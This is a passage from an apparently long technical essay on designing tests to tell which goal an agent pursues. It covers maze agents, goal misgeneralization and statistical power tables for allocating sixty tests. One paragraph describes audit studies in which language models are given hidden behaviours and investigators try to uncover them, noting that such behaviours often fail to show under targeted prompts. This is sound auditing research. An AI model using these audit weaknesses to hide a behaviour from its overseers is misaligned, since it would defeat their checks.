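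Giving each object its own value doesn't fully explain the agent's choices either. The remaining gap is nine times the roughly 0.01 that random variation over 100 episodes should produce. Some choices must depend on which two objects are together, unless the fitting procedure stopped well short of the best values. For example, an agent might prefer one object to another only when a third is out of view, or reach neither object in some pairs for reasons unrelated to what it values.

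With sixty tests per agent, a tester would probably not have noticed any of this, because a general test has only about a one in five chance of rejecting the colour-plus-shape model when the misfit averages 0.033 nats per test. An average over 276 pairs can be small even if the agent does something quite unexpected in a few of them. Still, a tester might reasonably decide that such a small misfit doesn't matter, since Brown and Young could predict the preferred object in nearly 90% of clear-cut pairs from a single score per object.

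### Letting the results choose the next test

Other recent methods save tests by choosing them as they go. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations by an expert whose goal is unknown. The method cycles evenly through the list until it has a rough estimate of the expert's reward function, then picks whichever environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

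The selection rule is closely related to the D-criterion and has the same weakness. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. If those features were "yellow" and "line", a choice between a green line and a red line would give no information about the weights, so the rule would never select it after the opening rounds. The opening rounds include every environment on the list, so a tester could use them to check for misfit, but they are meant to make the first estimate reliable.

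*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for revealing situations without naming the unintended goal. In one example, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, but it may learn to go to the corner instead. A second program proposes mazes in which the mouse falls as far short as possible of what an ideal cheese-seeker would achieve. If the mouse goes to the corner regardless of the cheese, these mazes have the cheese somewhere else. The researchers use this search to train agents, which makes them more likely to learn the intended goal but does not guarantee it.

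A tester could use the same search to look for mazes where the agent scores badly on both rival goals. This would be more efficient than an even spread of tests at finding behaviour that fits neither goal. But it would give up the even spread's guarantee, because a search can get stuck and miss a whole region of situations. The tester must also be able to score the agent against each rival goal in every maze the search proposes, which is easy for "reach the yellow object" and hard for most goals people attribute to language models.

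Work on language models has moved further from the two-rival problem. *AuditBench* (2026) and similar projects give a model a hidden behavior and test whether investigators can find it without a list of candidates. *AuditBench* mentions an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. Tests can therefore fail to show a behavior clearly even when the tester knows what it is and roughly how to provoke it, so a few uneventful tests are weak evidence that a behavior is absent.

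Some methods extend the list of hypotheses instead of choosing better tests. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write candidate reward functions as computer code and improve them by evolutionary search until they match an agent's recorded behavior. A person can read the result, and it need not resemble any goal proposed beforehand. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) computes a probability distribution over reward functions from a language model's outputs, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that many goals fit the same behavior. A narrow distribution shows only that few functions of the chosen form fit well, and all of them may be wrong. Both approaches still need varied tests, because a search over records of yellow gems and red lines cannot reveal the green channel.

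### Who chooses the list

The marker tests varied only in brightness, so sixty of them could cover the whole range. Maze situations vary in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew lines and gems in eight colours, which makes 16 objects and 120 pairs, twice as many as sixty tests can cover. Brown and Young's list has 276 pairs. Ten backgrounds would turn these into 2,760 situations, even with the size of the maze and the distance to each object held fixed.

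Those other features affected the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the preference between a red line and a yellow gem was quite different on textured backgrounds than on black ones, probably because the textures made some channels more useful than others. In the original mazes, size mattered because it affected whether the line was visible. A tester who recorded each test only as "yellow gem against red line" would have treated all these cases as repeats of the same test.

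With sixty tests, a tester can cover each feature evenly without covering every combination. Every test involves two objects, so each of Brown and Young's 24 objects could appear five times. The tester could vary the backgrounds and maze sizes so that each appears about equally often with each colour and shape. This would probably reveal an object or background that makes the agent behave very differently from what either rival hypothesis predicts. It would usually miss behaviour that depends on one particular combination, however the sixty tests were arranged.

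Any such plan still depends on someone's list of features. Langosco and colleagues used a red line and had no particular reason to try a green one. Brown and Young tested every pair on a much longer list, but their colours were black, red, blue and green. Without a yellow object, they could not repeat the test that first revealed the channel effect. As *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, behavioral measures of goals depend on what the researcher assumes about goals and agents. In the maze experiments, the researchers assumed that the agent divides objects into colours and shapes as people do.

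Testers can improve the list by basing it on what the agent receives as well as on what they see. The maze agent receives three grids of numbers, so an obvious precaution, requiring no theory about what the agent wants, would have been to include objects that appear in only one grid. This works much less well for a language model, because its input is text and nobody has an equally short list of the features it might use.

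Retraining can produce an agent that behaves differently, so agents have to be sampled too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and found several that behaved unlike all the others. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. If one agent in 500 is like this, a tester would have to examine about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one. This is a problem for someone who wants to vouch for the training procedure, but someone who plans to use one particular agent can spend all sixty tests on it.

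## The sixty tests under each rule, compared

The maze tests varied in more ways than sixty tests could cover, but only brightness varies in the marker example, so the rules' allocations can be compared directly. Putting thirty tests at each end is best for telling "box" from "marker". The 20/20/20 plan gives equal weight to finding a slope and finding a curve. Box and Draper's rule leads to 11/38/11, and Wiens's 1991 result to an even spread. Bischoff and Miller's design with r = ½ ("half-and-half" below) spreads thirty tests evenly and puts fifteen more at each end.

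### Efficiency on four measures

All five plans are symmetric around 0, so the first three scores need only three averages over the tests: m2, m4 and m6, the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶. For a departure of fixed size, the noncentrality is proportional to

- m2 for a slope, which is at most 1;
- m4 − m2² for a curve, which is at most 1/4;
- m6 − m4²/m2 for an S-shape, which is at most 1/16.

The subtractions remove the part of the curve or S-shape that a straight line can fit. The T-optimal plan for an S-shape, with tests at −1, −½, ½ and 1, reaches the maximum of 1/16. These brightnesses are the cosines of four equally spaced angles. Atkinson conjectured this pattern for polynomials two degrees apart, and Dette and colleagues proved it. The fourth score is Bischoff and Miller's guarantee against a misfit of any shape. It is the largest r for which the plan contains r times the even spread.

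Take half-and-half as an example. Half of its tests have x² = 1, and over the other half x², x⁴ and x⁶ average 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. So m2 = 2/3, m4 = 3/5 and m6 = 4/7, and the efficiencies are

- slope: 2/3 = 0.67;
- curve: 4 × (3/5 − 4/9) = 0.62;
- S-shape: 16 × (4/7 − 27/50) = 0.50;
- any shape: 0.50, the share spread evenly.

| Allocation | Separating the rivals | Detecting a curve | Detecting an S-shape | Guaranteed against any shape |
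|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at each end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20/20/20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 11/38/11 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Half-and-half | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table treats even spreads as continuous, but the scores of real tests depend on their exact placement. Six tests at each of ten equally spaced brightnesses from −1 to +1 score 0.41, 0.52 and 0.60 on the first three measures. These scores are all better than the continuous spread's because twelve of the sixty tests are exactly at the ends of the range. However, the guarantee for these tests covers only the ten brightnesses tested.

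### The chance of detection

Efficiencies alone don't show whether sixty tests are enough, so the next table gives the chances of detecting a slope of 0.5, slightly steeper than the 0.4 used earlier, and a curve of one standard deviation. The tester knows the noise level and uses two-sided tests with a 5% false-alarm rate. For half-and-half, the slope's noncentrality is 60 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 10. Its square root, 3.16, is 1.20 above the cut-off of 1.96, so the chance of detecting the slope is about 89%.

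| Allocation | Slope of 0.5 | Curve, test aimed at it | Curve, general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at each end | 97% | 5% | 5% |
| 20/20/20 | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| 11/38/11 | 65% | 96% | 96% |
| Even spread | 61% | 64% | about 30% |
| Half-and-half | 89% | 86% | about 50% |

The 5% in the top row is just the false-alarm rate. In the last two rows, the general test groups the spread tests at ten brightnesses.

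When there are more than three brightnesses, a test that is open to every shape has less power against any particular one, as in the earlier examples. *Distribution free goodness-of-fit tests for linear processes* reports the same effect for time series models. Tests aimed at one kind of departure were the most powerful against that kind, although a general test still did fairly well. One common general test also lost power as it included more terms.

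### 20/20/20 against half-and-half

These two plans separate the rivals equally well for any slope and any budget, because m2 is 2/3 in both, so the choice between them depends only on the misfit.

If the misfit is a curve, 20/20/20 is more likely to detect it. Half-and-half would need about 86 tests, rather than 60, to have the same chance. When the curve is half a standard deviation deep, 20/20/20 detects it 45% of the time and half-and-half 33%. The gap is widest, about 15 percentage points, at a depth of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. At 1.5, both plans detect the curve more than 99% of the time.

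A fair comparison of other shapes should use misfits of the same size. A curve of one standard deviation differs from the closest straight line by a root mean square of 0.30, and so does an S-shape whose x³ term has a coefficient of 1.97. The table compares these two with the least favorable shape of that size, again using a test aimed at each shape. It also includes a mixture of the two plans, with 15 tests spread evenly, 10 in the middle and 17 or 18 at each end.

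| Allocation | Curve | S-shape | Least favorable shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture | 92% | 52% | 21% |
| Half-and-half | 86% | 77% | 37% |
| Even spread | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Moving from 20/20/20 to half-and-half lowers the detection rate for the curve by nine points and raises it by 72 for an S-shape of the same size. The mixture lowers the rate for the curve by only three points and detects the slope as often as the other two plans. It seems a good choice for a tester who expects a curve but isn't sure.

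The last column is optimistic, because nobody can aim a test at a shape they haven't thought of. More realistically, an agent's effort might be two standard deviations higher between brightness 0.2 and 0.4, and the tester wouldn't know to look there. Suppose a tester using half-and-half runs one test aimed at a curve and one general test, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. Together they would detect a curve of one standard deviation about 80% of the time and the narrow band about half the time. With 20/20/20 and a single test, the figures are 95% and 5%. If these are the only two ways for both goals to fail, half-and-half is better when the narrow band has a probability above about a quarter.

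### When the assumed misfit changes the ranking

A simulation with sixty tests in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2013) shows how easily a ranking can change. It compared 18/24/18, 29/2/29, and six tests at each of ten evenly spaced brightnesses. It used a statistical test of whether the response was constant, which checks for a slope and a curve together.

When the slope was always half the size of the curve, 18/24/18 had the most power and the even spread the least. When the slope was fixed at 1/8 and the curve varied, 29/2/29 had the most power for curve coefficients up to about 0.1, but the least above 0.3. The 18/24/18 plan beat the even spread throughout. Dette and Titoff similarly concluded from their own simulations that which of two discrimination designs is better "depends sensitively on the alternative under consideration".

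A joint test like this one can reject "box" but can't show that "marker" is also wrong, because a slope alone can trigger it. The power to detect a curve on its own matters more when looking for shared misfit, and 29/2/29 has little of that power, with an efficiency of 0.13.

The same paper gives some support to 20/20/20. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish "box" from a response with a slope, a curve or both, and doesn't know the ratio between slope and curve. Dette and colleagues look for the plan with the highest guaranteed efficiency over a range of ratios. For a wide range, that plan is about 19/22/19, which keeps at least 64% of the best possible noncentrality whatever the ratio. By the same formula, 20/20/20 keeps at least 63%.

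They also replaced 10% of the noise with errors from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. All three plans lost power. The test also rejected a correct constant model too often with the even spread, and slightly too rarely with the other two plans. An agent that occasionally does something wild could therefore produce false alarms under an even spread, so the tester should look at the individual scores before concluding that a goal has failed.

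### More tests, or rivals that differ more

A larger budget favors spreading the tests. With 240 tests instead of sixty, a tester using an even spread would detect the slope of 0.5 about 99% of the time and the curve of one standard deviation slightly more often. The plans built around three brightnesses can hardly do better on either, and they still can't reveal an S-shape. For the mild S-shape from the earlier examples, 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³, the larger budget raises the chance of detection from 20% to 59% with half-and-half but leaves it at 5% with equal thirds.

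A larger difference between the rivals has much the same effect as a larger budget, because the slope's noncentrality depends on the number of tests multiplied by the square of the slope. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the slope needs a noncentrality of about 7.85. With N tests and a slope of b1, the largest share r that can go to an even spread is therefore

r = 1.5 × [1 − 7.85/(N × b1²)],

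or the whole budget if this comes to more than 1. A negative value means that no plan can reach 80%.

| Slope | 60 tests | 120 tests | 240 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | out of reach | out of reach | 27% |
| 0.3 | out of reach | 41% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 100% | 100% |

At a slope of 0.4, doubling the budget from 60 to 120 tests raises the share from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. At a slope of 1, an even spread of 60 tests separates the rivals about 99% of the time, so the tester can choose the plan entirely for how well it reveals misfit.

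At a slope of 0.2, even thirty tests at each end detect the difference only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 200 tests. A tester with sixty might do better to use them to look for misfit instead of trying to separate such similar rivals.

These figures apply to straight-line rivals, for which an even spread is about a third as efficient as the best plan. For the enzyme models of Atkinson and Bogacka, the even grid was at most 3.4% efficient. If the best plan had a 97% chance of telling those models apart, the grid would have about an 11% chance. Reserving only half the tests prevents so large a loss. Whatever parameters the wrong rival takes, its misfit on the free half is at least what the best plan guarantees for that many tests, so the whole design keeps at least 50% of the best noncentrality. In the same example, the chance of telling the models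 apart is then at least 78%.

That minimum depends on placing the free tests well, which can require a good guess about the rivals' parameters. Dette and colleagues compared the Michaelis-Menten curve with a version that adds a baseline. When they planned the tests for a baseline of −1/4 but the true value was −1, the plan's efficiency was below 15% over much of the range they examined. A tester who made the same mistake with half the budget could count on less than 8% efficiency, plus whatever the spread tests contributed.

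### Where the minimax and robust discrimination designs stand

Wiens's minimax designs for estimation don't have a single row in the efficiency table because they form a family. As the weight ν on bias rises from 0 to 1, the design changes from thirty tests at each end (the first row) to an even spread (the fourth row). To choose a design in between, Wiens suggests using the coefficient of maximum bias, the square root of the ratio of worst-case squared bias to variance. In his straight-line example, he asked for a coefficient of about one third and obtained the ν = 0.28 design described earlier. Its counterpart for the marker has efficiencies of about 0.86 for separating the rivals and 0.04 for detecting a curve, with no guarantee of detecting other shapes.

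A member from the middle of the family also scores poorly. With ν = 0.5 on the marker's scale, its four efficiencies are 0.42, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.68. Spreading 41 tests evenly and dividing the other 19 between the ends would give the same guarantee and raise the first three scores to about 0.55, 0.63 and 0.59. The minimax design is therefore worse for separating the rivals and discovering misfit. Its advantage, which the table doesn't show, is that it limits the error an undetected misfit can cause in the fitted line, whereas putting 19 tests exactly at the ends leaves that error unlimited.

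Wiens's robust discrimination designs are harder to place. When one linear rival is a special case of the other, as with "box" and "marker", Wiens notes that the problem reduces to testing whether the extra parameters are zero, and he refers readers to other robust methods. His examples are nonlinear, and his power figures are for the hardest pair of responses within the two neighborhoods. That power depends heavily on how the experimenter fixes the rivals' parameters. In one set of examples, the noise was a tenth of the average response and both neighborhoods had a radius of 0.05. The power was 31% when he fixed the parameters from an exponential curve and 98% when he used a straight line. With no allowance for misfit, the benchmark power was 100% in both cases.

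Applying the same idea to the marker would mean spreading the repeated tests over brightnesses near the two ends. If each group of thirty covered the outermost tenth of the range, for example, the four efficiencies would be about 0.81, 0.04, 0.14 and 0. The tests could still hardly detect a curve, and the small gain on the S-shape comes from the variation in brightness within each group.
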